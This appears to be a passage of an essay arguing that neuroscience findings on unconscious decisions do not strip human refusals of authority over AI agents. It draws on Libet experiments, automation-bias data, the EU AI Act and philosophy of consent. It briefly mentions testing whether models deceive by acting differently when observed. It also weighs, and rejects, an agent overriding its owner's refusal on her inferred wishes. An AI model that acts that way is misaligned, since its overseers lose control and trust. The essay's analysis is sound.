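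How much time remains is uncertain. Schurger and colleagues' 2021 review argues that the result undermines Libet's conscious veto, because people become aware of the urge at about the moment they can no longer stop. However, the participants needed time to see the red light and react to it, whereas people who change their own minds have no light to wait for. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* estimates 130 milliseconds from a different kind of experiment, and *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial.

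### Asking people before they move

To test the early build-up, Gavenas and colleagues asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar when they felt like it. On some trials, a tone sounded before they pressed it. The students then had to keep still if they could, and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard the tone. They answered yes after 27 per cent of the tones and no after 40 per cent, and were unsure after 9 per cent. After the remaining 24 per cent, they pressed the bar anyway.

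If the readiness potential begins with an unconscious decision that people can then report, the build-up should be larger before a "yes" than before a "no". Gavenas and colleagues found no difference in the 20 participants with a usable readiness potential. The data were about 11 times more probable if the two kinds of trial were the same than if they differed. There was a build-up before the tones that people failed to obey, when they were presumably just about to move. Earlier studies had found a readiness potential before "yes" answers, and the researchers reproduced that finding when they counted the failures to stop as "yes" answers.

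Gavenas and colleagues then simulated the experiment with several models. The traditional model, in which an unconscious decision sets off the build-up, predicted a difference between "yes" and "no" that the recordings did not show. An accumulator model like the one from 2012 matched the recordings, provided that people answered according to whether activity rose or fell just after the tone. This gives some support to the late-decision account, but only if people's answers depend on the activity behind the readiness potential. If they depend on something else, all the models fit equally well. The answers may instead depend on a drop in rhythmic activity over the motor cortex, which was larger before "yes" answers, although the statistical evidence for this difference was mixed.

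### The trouble with W time

Libet's comparison also depends on people knowing when they first felt the urge. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (2009), William Banks and Eve Isham asked people to press a button and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after the press. The longer the delay, the later people said they had decided, though the beep came too late to change when they had decided. In *Manipulating the Experienced Onset of Intention after Action Execution* (2007), Hakwan Lau and two colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of a part of the frontal cortex involved in planning movement, applied 200 milliseconds after a movement, made people report that their intention had come earlier.

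People evidently work out the time of an intention partly from what happens afterwards. The shifts in these experiments were too small to account for Libet's gap of 350 milliseconds, but they show that a W time is an estimate made after the event and may not directly measure when awareness began.

Other methods give earlier times than the clock. Gavenas and colleagues note that when researchers interrupt people at random and infer when they began to intend a movement, the estimate is usually one to two seconds before the movement, compared with about 200 milliseconds using the clock. If these estimates are right, people become aware of their intention at or before the onset of many readiness potentials. But the method assumes that people can judge their own state instantly and that the question does not disturb it. If the judgement takes 300 milliseconds, the estimate will be 300 milliseconds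 too early. In the thesis *From intention to action*, Jeay-Bizot (2026) used a method based on how open people's reports of an intention are to suggestion, and also found onsets closer to those of the brain signals.

The measured start of the gap, when brain activity begins to build up, is also unreliable. The thesis reports that baseline correction, the routine step of setting each recording to zero during an early period, can change when a build-up seems to begin and how large it looks.

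*A Meta-analysis of Libet-style Experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined the results of studies that had used similar methods. The order of events was largely the one Libet had reported, with brain activity first, then the reported intention, then the movement. The length of the interval between brain activity and intention remained very uncertain because few studies had measured both. Combining studies helps with small samples, but it cannot remove a fault they share. If averaging backwards from movements creates an apparent onset, it will do so in every study.

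Doubts about W time weaken Libet's claim that awareness comes late. They also weaken an argument that Schurger and colleagues make for the accumulator model, which is that people report deciding at about the time when activity crosses the threshold.

### The case for an early decision

The late-decision account has not been proved. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) sets out what is missing. Haynes had worked on both the seven-second brain scans and the veto experiment. The paper tests the accumulator model by simulation and compares it with a rival, but reports no new experiment on people.

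Nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that are supposed to produce the readiness potential. Researchers infer them from averages, and a model without any fluctuations during the trial fits those averages about as well. In this rival, the linear ballistic accumulator, activity starts at a random level *x*₀ and rises in a straight line at a random speed *v*. The time until it reaches the threshold β is:

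T = (β − x₀)/v

In the simulations by Bogler and colleagues, activity starts between 0 and 4,000, and the threshold is 6,000. If a trial starts at 2,000 and activity rises by 1 per millisecond, the movement comes after four seconds, and nothing in the meantime changes that. The model reproduces the readiness potential and the typical spread of waiting times. It also predicts faster responses to a click when activity is already high, so the click experiment does not favor either model.

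The rival model fixes the timing early, but this does little to support Libet. The timing is fixed at the start of the trial, so the onset of the readiness potential is no more special than in the 2012 model. It is also doubtful that fixing a starting level and a speed amounts to deciding. Turning on a tap may settle when a bath will overflow, but the bath has not decided anything. Gavenas and colleagues had to add a delay of two and a half seconds to give the rival model's straight line the curve of a readiness potential, and even then the model did not match their results with the tone.

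Bogler and colleagues also object to descriptions of the 2012 model that attribute the movement to noise. They added up the two inputs from the start of each simulated trial until activity crossed the threshold. The steady push contributed 0.7 on average and the noise contributed zero. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak one who rattles it. In a later version of the model, from Schurger's *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), *I*/*k* is 0.167 and the threshold is 0.126, so the push would be enough to cross the threshold without any noise.

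The averages are less damaging than they look. Noise that is as likely to be negative as positive will average zero on this measure however important it is, and Bogler and colleagues agree that noise explains all the variation in when people move in the model. Their point about the push is sound, but the push represents the demand to move at some time soon, which participants had knowingly agreed to. Its early contribution therefore hardly suggests that the brain decided before the person knew.

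*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence for early preparation. People waited for a target to appear on a screen and could choose to skip the wait. In other blocks, they skipped only when instructed. Brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so when people chose the moment themselves. This suggests that a consistent process leads up to a self-initiated movement. The accumulator model could reproduce the result only if the noise decreased beforehand. Schurger and colleagues replied in a 2021 review that a change before an event, like the readiness potential, need not be preparation for it. That is true, but the model still needs the extra assumption that something in the brain reduces the noise before the threshold is crossed.

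Recordings from inside the brain could also support the early-decision account. Aflalo and colleagues found that activity in parietal neurons ramped up on single trials, so averaging across trials cannot have created the ramp. But a ramp on a single trial could still be activity building toward a threshold, so it matters whether similar ramps also occur when no movement follows.

The accumulator model does not explain the left-or-right predictions as easily, because it was built to account for when people move, not which movement they choose. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene suggest extending the model to such choices. If someone is a little hungry and a little thirsty, fluctuations might tip the balance between reaching for a muffin and reaching for a coffee. That would fit the scans' accuracy of about 60 per cent. Jeay-Bizot's thesis reports that when decisions feel spontaneous to the people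 making them, the early signals do not indicate which option they will choose. This conflicts with the scanning studies, perhaps because the choices differed in how spontaneous they were.

Bogler and colleagues regard the debate between early and late decisions as unsettled. The 2021 review agrees, but argues that the late-decision account is simpler and that its opponents now bear the burden of proof. The evidence against treating the onset of the readiness potential as a decision is strong, because the build-up predicts movement poorly, people can stop after it begins, and averaging fluctuations can produce it. The evidence that no commitment occurs earlier is much weaker. Recordings from individual neurons, with matched trials in which people do not move, would test this better than more scalp averages.

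Premise 1 therefore holds only in a modest sense. Activity before awareness can make a movement more likely or affect its timing, but the experiments have not shown that the brain has already decided. A late decision would not prove that the conscious person makes it either, because crossing a threshold is also an event in the brain. Schurger and colleagues leave open whether the feeling of deciding helps cause the movement.

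## Do the findings apply to the decisions people make when overseeing AI?

Even if the brain did settle a wrist movement before the person knew, the argument from unconscious decisions works only if the same is true of choices like the one about the roofer's bill. Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, and nothing depended on when they moved. An owner who refuses a $900 payment usually has a reason, and the refusal affects the roofer.

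In his 2013 article *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the philosopher Alfred Mele thinks it is unwarranted to conclude from the experiments that no bodily action has a conscious decision among its causes. Sceptics about free will often draw this conclusion after arguing that the movements in the experiments had no such cause. Signing a petition against the death penalty and proposing marriage are also bodily actions, and nobody has tested whether people do them in the same way as they flex a wrist or press a button.

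### Choosing between charities

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary and consequential choices in the same people. Twenty people took part, and the results cover 18. Participants first rated a list of 50 causes. On each trial, they then saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks of trials, the key press determined which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. Occasional memory tests made sure that people read the names even when their choice made no difference.

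The participants evidently treated consequential and arbitrary choices differently. They took 2.33 seconds on average over consequential choices and 0.99 seconds over arbitrary ones. Their consequential choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent, about chance, for arbitrary choices.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but could not distinguish it from zero before the consequential ones. In 14 of the 18 participants, brain activity showed a significant slope in the last second before an arbitrary choice, but only 5 showed one before a consequential choice. The extra time people spent thinking about consequential choices does not seem to explain the difference. It remained when the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones, which cut the gap in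 timing to about a quarter of a second.

It is less certain whether the readiness potential was absent or only very weak. One analysis of the consequential choices was inconclusive. After the researchers changed the baseline period, the data were about three times as probable without a readiness potential as with one.

To explain the result, Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model, in which a movement follows when fluctuating activity reaches a threshold. Their version has two accumulators for the value of the options and two more for noise, one for each hand. In a consequential choice, a value accumulator reaches the threshold and triggers the key press. The noise accumulators have no threshold in this case, so they are at a random level when the key is pressed, and averaging many trials gives an almost flat line. In an arbitrary choice, a noise accumulator triggers the press,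 and the average shows the usual build-up.

The researchers fitted their model to easy choices. When the choice mattered, the push was 0.23 towards the charity the person had rated higher and 0.06 towards the other, with noise of 0.08. When it did not matter, the pushes were 0.24 and 0.21, with noise of 0.22. The noise was therefore about half the difference between the two pushes in the first case and seven times the difference in the second. The researchers do not claim that only their model would fit.

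Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show that conscious thought controls consequential choices. They distrust the clock method and did not ask for a W time, so they could not compare brain activity with awareness. They also found that the lateralised readiness potential, the signal that Haggard and Eimer had linked to awareness, was the same before both kinds of choice. They point out that some brain activity must come before any decision, unless the mind works without the brain.

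### A result in the opposite direction

Six years later, a group that included Maoz found a stronger readiness potential before choices that mattered, although they had expected it to be the same or weaker (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025, *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*). They asked 50 people to choose between two packages of virtual paint by squeezing a handgrip with the left or right hand. The paint filled buckets that were worth money to the participant in rewarded blocks and nothing in unrewarded ones. Some rewarded blocks were harder because both parts of each package, rather than just one, counted towards the reward.

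The evidence for the difference is modest. Pech and colleagues compared the unrewarded choices with both the easy and the hard rewarded ones, using the slope and the average size of the readiness potential. In these four comparisons, the data were two to four times as probable if there was a difference as if there was none, and only two comparisons passed the researchers' threshold of three. The hard choices did not produce a clearly stronger readiness potential than the easy ones, so having something to gain seems to have mattered more than how much people had to think.

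The two tasks differed in several ways that might explain the conflict. Participants in the 2025 study had to wait at least a second before responding, and they earned money for themselves by comparing quantities. Those in the charity study compared causes and responded as soon as they could. Each choice in the charity study also had only a chance of leading to the $1,000 donation, because a lottery among all the participants decided whose choice would count, as Pech and colleagues explain.

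Some of the extra brain activity may also have come from preparing a stronger squeeze. People squeezed the handgrips slightly harder when there was a reward, and earlier research that Pech and colleagues cite found larger readiness potentials when people exert more effort.

Three other groups found no significant difference between choices that mattered and choices that did not. In one experiment, participants played a game in which they tried to save a cartoon whale. In another, they gave moral judgements that they wrongly believed would be used in criminal trials. The third compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump. Pech and colleagues reply that the statistics used in these studies could not show that there was no difference.

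The 2019 and 2025 studies leave open whether a readiness potential regularly comes before a consequential choice, and what makes it stronger or weaker. Neither recorded when people became aware of deciding. Even if the 2025 result is right, it does little to support premise 1, because a build-up that does not commit the brain to a wrist movement need not commit it to a choice about money. Both studies are evidence against treating arbitrary choices as representative of all choices. Maoz and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to extend the laboratory findings to consequential decisions now has to justify doing so.

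### Acting now and deciding for later

Mele calls an intention to do something now proximal and an intention to do something later distal. If the owner decides on Sunday to go through her bills on Monday, she has a distal intention. When she reaches for her phone on Monday to open the first bill, she has a proximal one.

Libet timed only proximal intentions, which are intentions to act right away. Before he recorded anything, his students had consciously agreed to take part and planned to move whenever they felt like it. Without that plan, they would not have been waiting for an urge to flex, so a conscious decision helped cause each movement, even if the last step towards it began unconsciously.

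The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, one of Pech's co-authors, argues that a distal intention still exerts control after the proximal one has formed, and that both act alongside unconscious processes. In her model, the student's plan would start the experiment and also keep the student using the right hand and watching the spot of light while the urges came and went.

None of these experiments compared the timing of brain activity with the moment the students became aware of their decision to take part. Brain activity surely came before that decision too, but a sceptic who points this out is relying on Harari's argument that every decision has causes.

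### Four kinds of oversight decision

People oversee AI agents by setting standing rules, reviewing plans, approving individual actions and stopping the system. These decisions resemble Libet's task to very different degrees:

| Decision | What sets the timing | Difference between the options | Usual time for thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending a wrist in Libet's experiment | The participant's urge | None | None needed |
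| Setting a standing rule | The overseer's own planning | Often large | Minutes or days |
| Reviewing a plan | The AI presents the plan | Often large | Seconds to hours |
| Approving a prompt | The AI asks permission | Usually small, occasionally large | A second or two |
| Pressing a stop button | Something seems to go wrong | Large | Often very little |

Setting a standing rule is the decision least like the laboratory task. Suppose the owner tells her agent never to pay more than $500 without asking. When the roofer's invoice arrives, the agent holds the payment while she is asleep or at work. Libet's results are about the intention to act now, and she needs no such intention when the agent applies the rule. A readiness potential may have come before she typed the first letter of the rule, but it would not explain why she chose $500 rather than $5,000.

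Reviewing a plan is more like choosing between the charities, though it usually takes longer. The agent might propose to get three quotes for the roof, choose the cheapest and pay a deposit. She can compare the steps with what she wants and change one of them. If Maoz and colleagues are right, her decision depends largely on her reasons and little on random fluctuations. Fluctuations might still affect exactly when she presses "reject", since a delay of half a second makes no difference.

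Of the decisions people make when overseeing AI, answering a permission prompt is most like pressing a button in a laboratory, because it involves two options and one quick movement. But the agent's request prompts the movement, so it is not self-initiated in Libet's sense, and the options usually differ in some way that matters to the overseer. The resemblance grows if she stops reading the prompts, because her reasons then have less influence on which button she presses. Neither neuroscience alone nor the prompt's appearance can show whether she has stopped reading.

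Pressing a stop button is also a response to something outside the person, so we can learn little about it from the experiments on self-initiated movement. The nearest evidence is the veto experiment with the red light, but people in it only had to hold back their own movement. A person usually has to make a movement to stop a machine, and the machine carries on until they do. In an emergency, the hand may well start moving before the person has put the danger into words, as a driver's foot goes to the brake when a child runs into the road. This quick reaction still serves the overseer's earlier intention to halt the system if it became dangerous.

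Some decisions made under pressure leave more room for judgement. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov correctly believed that the warning was false and decided not to alert his superiors. An experiment on spontaneous finger movements is a poor guide to his decision, which responded to an outside event, carried enormous stakes and went against the system's warning.

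### Why people approve without reading

Many quick approvals are unreflective, but automation bias, repetition and lack of time are more ordinary explanations than unconscious brain activity. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, defines automation bias as the human tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output.

Some of the best figures come from coding agents, which write software and ask the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39 per cent of the time.

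A program that always guessed "approve" would therefore predict the answers to permission prompts with 97 per cent accuracy, far better than the brain scans predicted button presses. But it would miss every refusal, and an overseer's role is to refuse when necessary.

Most of the commands behind the 97 per cent figure are probably safe, so the figure does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which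 reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

People refused far less often after many prompts, and they reject plans 13 times as often as prompts. Unconscious decision-making does not explain these differences, because if every decision begins before the person is aware of it, that applies equally to early prompts, later prompts and plans. Repetition and the kind of question are much better explanations, although plans also give people more to disagree with.

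The experiment may exaggerate how careless users are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product. However, its data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose different settings may also do different kinds of work.

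People can be just as careless with standing rules, even though they have time to think about them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written rules allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

These results support asking people fewer questions and saving their attention for the important ones, but not letting an AI overrule a refusal. The automated check blocks actions that seem dangerous, and users who disagree can switch it off or run the command themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

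Time pressure could cause similar problems in war. An article in War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, predicts that people who have to keep up with machine-speed systems will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI recommendations and change settings without permission. Control would then pass to the machines in practice, whatever the official procedure. This is a forecast, but the mechanism it describes is close to what happened to the testers after 50 prompts.

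### Automation bias in European law

The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this two-person rule for policing, migration and border control.

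Being aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, a warning at the start of a session would still leave people with a fiftieth prompt to answer, whereas a design with fewer prompts would not.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment rescheduled the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

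### What military overseers do not know

The AI Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Maoz, the first author of the charity study and a critic of Libet's conclusions, discussed such systems in an April 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion*. Maoz (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions is comforting but provides little control.

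His reason is what he calls an "intention gap" between what the system calculates and what the overseer can understand before approving a strike. An officer may see a recommended target without knowing what goal led the system to recommend it. Maoz wants more research into how AI systems work inside, including mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's components to find out what they do. He also wants to study these systems with methods that neuroscientists developed for human intentions.

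This criticism of oversight does not depend on when the officer's decision begins. An officer could think consciously about a target for an hour and still lack the information that Maoz considers essential, while someone who had it could make a good decision in a few seconds, whatever brain activity came first.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, agrees that oversight can be an illusion but objects to describing AI systems as having intentions. Its main example is an American strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. According to the reply, a preliminary military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, while public satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. The reply concludes that the AI involved had no hidden aim and that someone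 should have checked the age of the data.

The reply proposes testing each part of a targeting system separately, publishing the error rates and allowing the system into use only if it outperforms the existing human process. A naval officer can authorise a Tomahawk missile without understanding its guidance algorithm, but needs to know how well the missile performs and when it fails. On this view, the same kind of knowledge would be enough for AI.

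The Minab example supports this less firmly than it seems to. The American commander confirmed that AI tools had processed intelligence during the campaign, but that does not establish that they selected the school. According to the reply, though, human analysts, lawyers and commanders approved the strike, so the case shows how little an approval is worth when the people giving it have old information.

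The comparison with a missile also assumes that an AI system behaves in use as it did in testing. The reply mentions that researchers look for deception by checking whether a model acts differently when it is being observed. If it does, its published error rates will be misleading, and the officer will again need to know what goal it is pursuing. Tests and interpretability research would both help the officer decide whether to approve an action, but neither gives the system a reason to ignore a refusal.

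## Must a choice begin consciously to deserve respect?

Premise 3 of the argument from unconscious decisions is that a choice has authority only if the conscious person makes it. Suppose the experiments proved everything Libet thought they did, and that the result extends from wrist movements to household bills. Whether the owner's refusal still obliges her agent to hold the roofer's $900 depends on why people's choices deserve respect.

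The philosopher Morris gives a common version of the premise, that a person controls an action only if it is "in some way the result of a conscious decision". The words "in some way" can be read strictly or leniently. A strict reader might require awareness to precede any brain activity that leads to the choice. A more lenient reader would require only that awareness contribute to the choice, which is possible even if the decision began unconsciously.

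### The demand for a conscious beginning

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that nobody could ever meet the strict requirement, whatever scientists discovered about the brain. Applied to the roofer's bill, his argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the owner controls her decision only if she consciously starts it.
2. Starting a decision is something she does, so she has to control that too. Otherwise the decision would begin without her control after all.
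3. By step 1, she controls the starting only if she consciously starts it, with an earlier decision to begin deciding.
4. That earlier decision needs a still earlier one, and so on without end.

Nobody can make an endless series of decisions before answering a question about a bill. Levy concludes that Libet's experiments add no new threat to freedom, because if an unconscious beginning rules out control, free will was already impossible before Libet ran them.

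According to the blog Conscious Entities, Levy does not find it worrying in itself that people become aware of a decision after making it. Forming an intention is an event, and we would expect people to register an event after it happens. It would be odder if they became aware of decisions they had not yet made.

The regress does not prove that people control their decisions, because someone could accept every step and conclude that control is impossible. But if a choice had to begin consciously to have authority, no signature, vote or refusal would ever have had authority, and surgeons would never have needed their patients' consent. Most people would rather give up the requirement than accept those consequences.

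Many philosophers reply to Libet by pointing out gaps between his results and the conclusion that there is no free will. Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, argues that the results, if established, would still threaten free will because people's experience of acting would be inaccurate. The owner may feel that her conscious will started the refusal, and she may be wrong. But people are often wrong about how they came to do something, such as why they booked a restaurant, and this does not undo what they did.

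### Causes that spoil a choice

Some causes do deprive a choice of its authority, and a defender of premise 3 could say that unconscious brain activity is one of them. Scanlon (1986) examines a more general version of this worry in *The Significance of Choice*. He starts from what he calls the Causal Thesis, that human actions, thoughts and decisions follow from earlier events by causal laws like those in the rest of nature. The thesis allows for chance, but only of the ordinary physical kind.

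Scanlon imagines learning that outside forces, such as electrical stimulation of the nervous system, produced someone's intentions a few minutes ago. Blaming that person would seem wrong. But if the Causal Thesis is true, outside causes produce everyone's intentions, and ordinary cases differ only in the kind of cause and how long it takes to work.

The same problem arises for consent. People generally think an outcome is more legitimate if those affected agreed to it, but not if they agreed under hypnosis or after brainwashing. If hypnosis invalidates agreement simply because it is an outside cause, then all agreement is invalid, and choice never makes anything legitimate. Scanlon therefore looks for a better explanation of what is wrong with hypnosis, one that does not also invalidate ordinary choices.

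A promising explanation is that the hypnotist's purposes have replaced the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". If a rival roofer frightened the owner with a false story about fraud, her refusal would result partly from his manipulation. The unconscious activity behind an ordinary refusal takes place in the same brain that stores her memories of the leaking roof, so it is hardly an external force.

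A conscious beginning doesn't guarantee authority either. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber may decide consciously from start to finish, but the robber gains no right to the money. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, uses this example and adds a harder one, in which oppressed people consent to the conditions of their oppression. He discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they can get, as when the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach. Enoch argues that such preferences are not fully autonomous when injustice helped cause them. In both examples, the threat or the injustice weakens the consent, regardless of the order of events in the brain.

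### Why choices deserve respect

In medicine, the rule of informed consent lets one patient veto a treatment that many expert physicians favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven main arguments for this rule: protection, autonomy, the prevention of abuse, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. Philosophers have also given more general reasons for respecting choices. None of those below requires awareness to come first, but they differ in what they do require of it:

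| Why a choice deserves respect | What awareness has to do |
|---|---|
| The person usually knows best what is good for them | Nothing in particular, if their knowledge shapes the choice |
| People have reasons to want outcomes to depend on their choices | Let them recognise the alternatives |
| Consent and commands change what others may do | Let them understand what they are allowing or ordering |
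| The person stands behind the desire | Probably let them reflect on it, after it has arisen |
| The person responds to reasons | Nothing in particular, if the process responds to reasons without it |

#### The best judge

Mill begins *On Liberty* (1859) by setting aside "the so-called Liberty of the Will". His subject is how much power society may have over the individual, so he does not base his defence of choice on a theory of how decisions arise.

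In a later chapter, *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, Mill argues that people care most about their own well-being and know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong in general or just wrong about this person. Others may offer advice and even press it on someone, but that person is the "final judge". The owner may know that water came through the bedroom ceiling this morning, and that knowledge can lead her to refuse whether or not her decision began consciously.

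Premise 4 threatens this reason for respecting choice more than any other. If a machine knew more about the owner's good than she did, Mill's claim about knowledge would favour the machine, and evidence that people misreport their reasons makes this easier to imagine. The off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine should let a person turn it off, justifies deference to the person on similar grounds, because her choice gives the machine information.

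But Mill also claims that the mistakes people make when they ignore advice are a lesser evil than letting others force them towards what those others think is good for them. Better predictions would mean the machine made fewer mistakes, but they would not make it acceptable for the machine to force people. Mill limits this protection to conduct that affects only the person concerned. If the owner really owes the roofer $900, the roofer can take her to court, but her own agent is still not entitled to overrule her.

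#### The value of choosing

In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon argues that people often have good reason to want what happens to depend on how they respond to a set of alternatives. Some of these reasons are instrumental. For example, a diner who orders from a menu is more likely to get a meal she enjoys. Her choice has to reflect her tastes to serve this purpose, but it doesn't have to begin consciously.

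Better predictions by software weaken the instrumental case for letting people choose, but leave the other reasons largely intact. A woman may want to pick her husband's birthday present herself because one chosen by software would express less of what she feels for him. Another reason is symbolic. An adult whose agent overrules her about her own roof is being treated like a child, even if the agent is right. A patient might not care to choose between two nearly identical antibiotics and still want the doctor to offer her the choice.

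#### Consent and command

Consent can change other people's rights and duties, as well as provide evidence of what someone wants. It can turn "a trespass into a dinner party", in the legal scholar Heidi Hurd's phrase, which Enoch quotes. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power. Enoch explains it by the value of autonomy, because people without this power could not shape their own lives. If the owner's consent did not affect what others were allowed to do with her money, the money would not really be hers. The philosopher David Owens likewise emphasises people's interest in controlling what others are allowed to do, which differs from their interest in what others actually do.

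Unlike consent, which removes a duty, a command imposes one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a command from someone with authority is a reason both to obey and to disregard some of the considerations against obeying. If the owner's "Don't send it" has this force, the agent should not weigh it alongside the late fee and her payment history.

However, part of Raz's theory seems to support Harari. Raz held that one party normally has authority over another if the second will act on the right reasons more reliably by obeying than by deciding alone. Google Maps might meet this condition for a driver, and an AI agent might meet it for its owner. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. People who accept premise 4 would still have to show that a given decision falls outside this exception.

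Consent and commands require understanding, but they do not have to begin consciously. A patient who does not know that a procedure is surgery cannot validly consent to it. Similarly, courts examining a contract may consider whether the signer understood it and whether anyone used threats or lies, but they do not examine the brain activity that preceded the decision to sign.

#### Standing behind a desire

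According to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, people can have desires that are not fully their own. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug and wishes he did not. A desire is fully a person's own when they also want to have it and to act on it. Suppose the owner refuses to pay because the roofer reminds her of a man she dislikes. If she would be ashamed of this reason, her refusal represents her less well than refusing because the roof leaks would.

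A desire can begin unconsciously and still receive this kind of endorsement, because it has to exist before anyone can approve of it. But endorsement faces its own regress: if a desire needs the approval of a higher desire, that higher desire seems to need approval too. Frankfurt later answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire. The commitment need not begin consciously either, since requiring that would lead to Levy's regress.

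#### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The process must be able to recognise good reasons to act differently and, at least sometimes, to act on them. The owner's refusal to pay is some evidence of such control if she would have paid had the roof been dry. An unconscious process can respond to reasons, as when a driver brakes for a child before thinking about it.

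Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about moral responsibility, not why others should comply with a choice, but it helps explain why doctors check that patients can understand and weigh information before accepting a refusal of treatment. It also counts against generalising from Libet's students, who had hardly any reasons to guide their choices.

### The last word and one's deepest commitments

A person who loses control over a decision can lose two different things, which Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls sovereignty and non-alienation. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation is having the matter go according to one's own deep commitments.

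Enoch illustrates sovereignty by describing how his daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, so her refusal does not alienate him from his own life. But if he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, because whether to salt his food is his decision.

He illustrates non-alienation with two patients who need a blood transfusion. One refuses because he is terrified of needles, a fear he does not identify with. The other refuses because she is a Christian Scientist and her religion forbids the treatment. A doctor who gives either of them blood while they are conscious violates their sovereignty, and in her case also attacks a commitment at the centre of her life. If both lose consciousness, most of the problem with treating the anxious patient disappears, but the problem with treating the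 Christian Scientist remains because she would still have refused.

Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under other conditions. Enoch argues that it can sometimes protect non-alienation but cannot replace the exercise of sovereignty. If he has asked for the salt, it doesn't matter that he would have declined it after talking to his doctor. He compares relying on hypothetical consent here to telling thirsty people that there would have been water if things had been different.

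One objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for an act. Suppose a doctor may give an unconscious patient blood because she would have agreed, and she would have agreed because she wants to live. Then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch replies that a doctor who respects the Christian Scientist's refusal does not regard Christian Science as a good reason, and probably thinks it false. The doctor respects the refusal because the commitment is the patient's own. A Jehovah's Witness with quite different beliefs would have the same claim to respect.

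In the roofer's case, the agent's inference that the owner wants to pay is a claim about her hypothetical consent. Even if the claim is correct, it can only help with non-alienation. Paying or not paying a roofer doesn't involve anyone's deepest commitments, so sovereignty is nearly all that matters here, as with the salt. Sovereignty depends on whose decision it is and what she actually decided, not on how her brain produced the decision.

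Respecting someone's sovereignty can include correcting their slips. Enoch considers a composer who seems to have written a wrong note. An editor who fixes it may be respecting her sovereignty, but not if the composer insists that the note is right. Similarly, if the owner types $9,000 for a $900 bill, the agent should check the figure with her. If she confirms it, paying less would not respect her decision.

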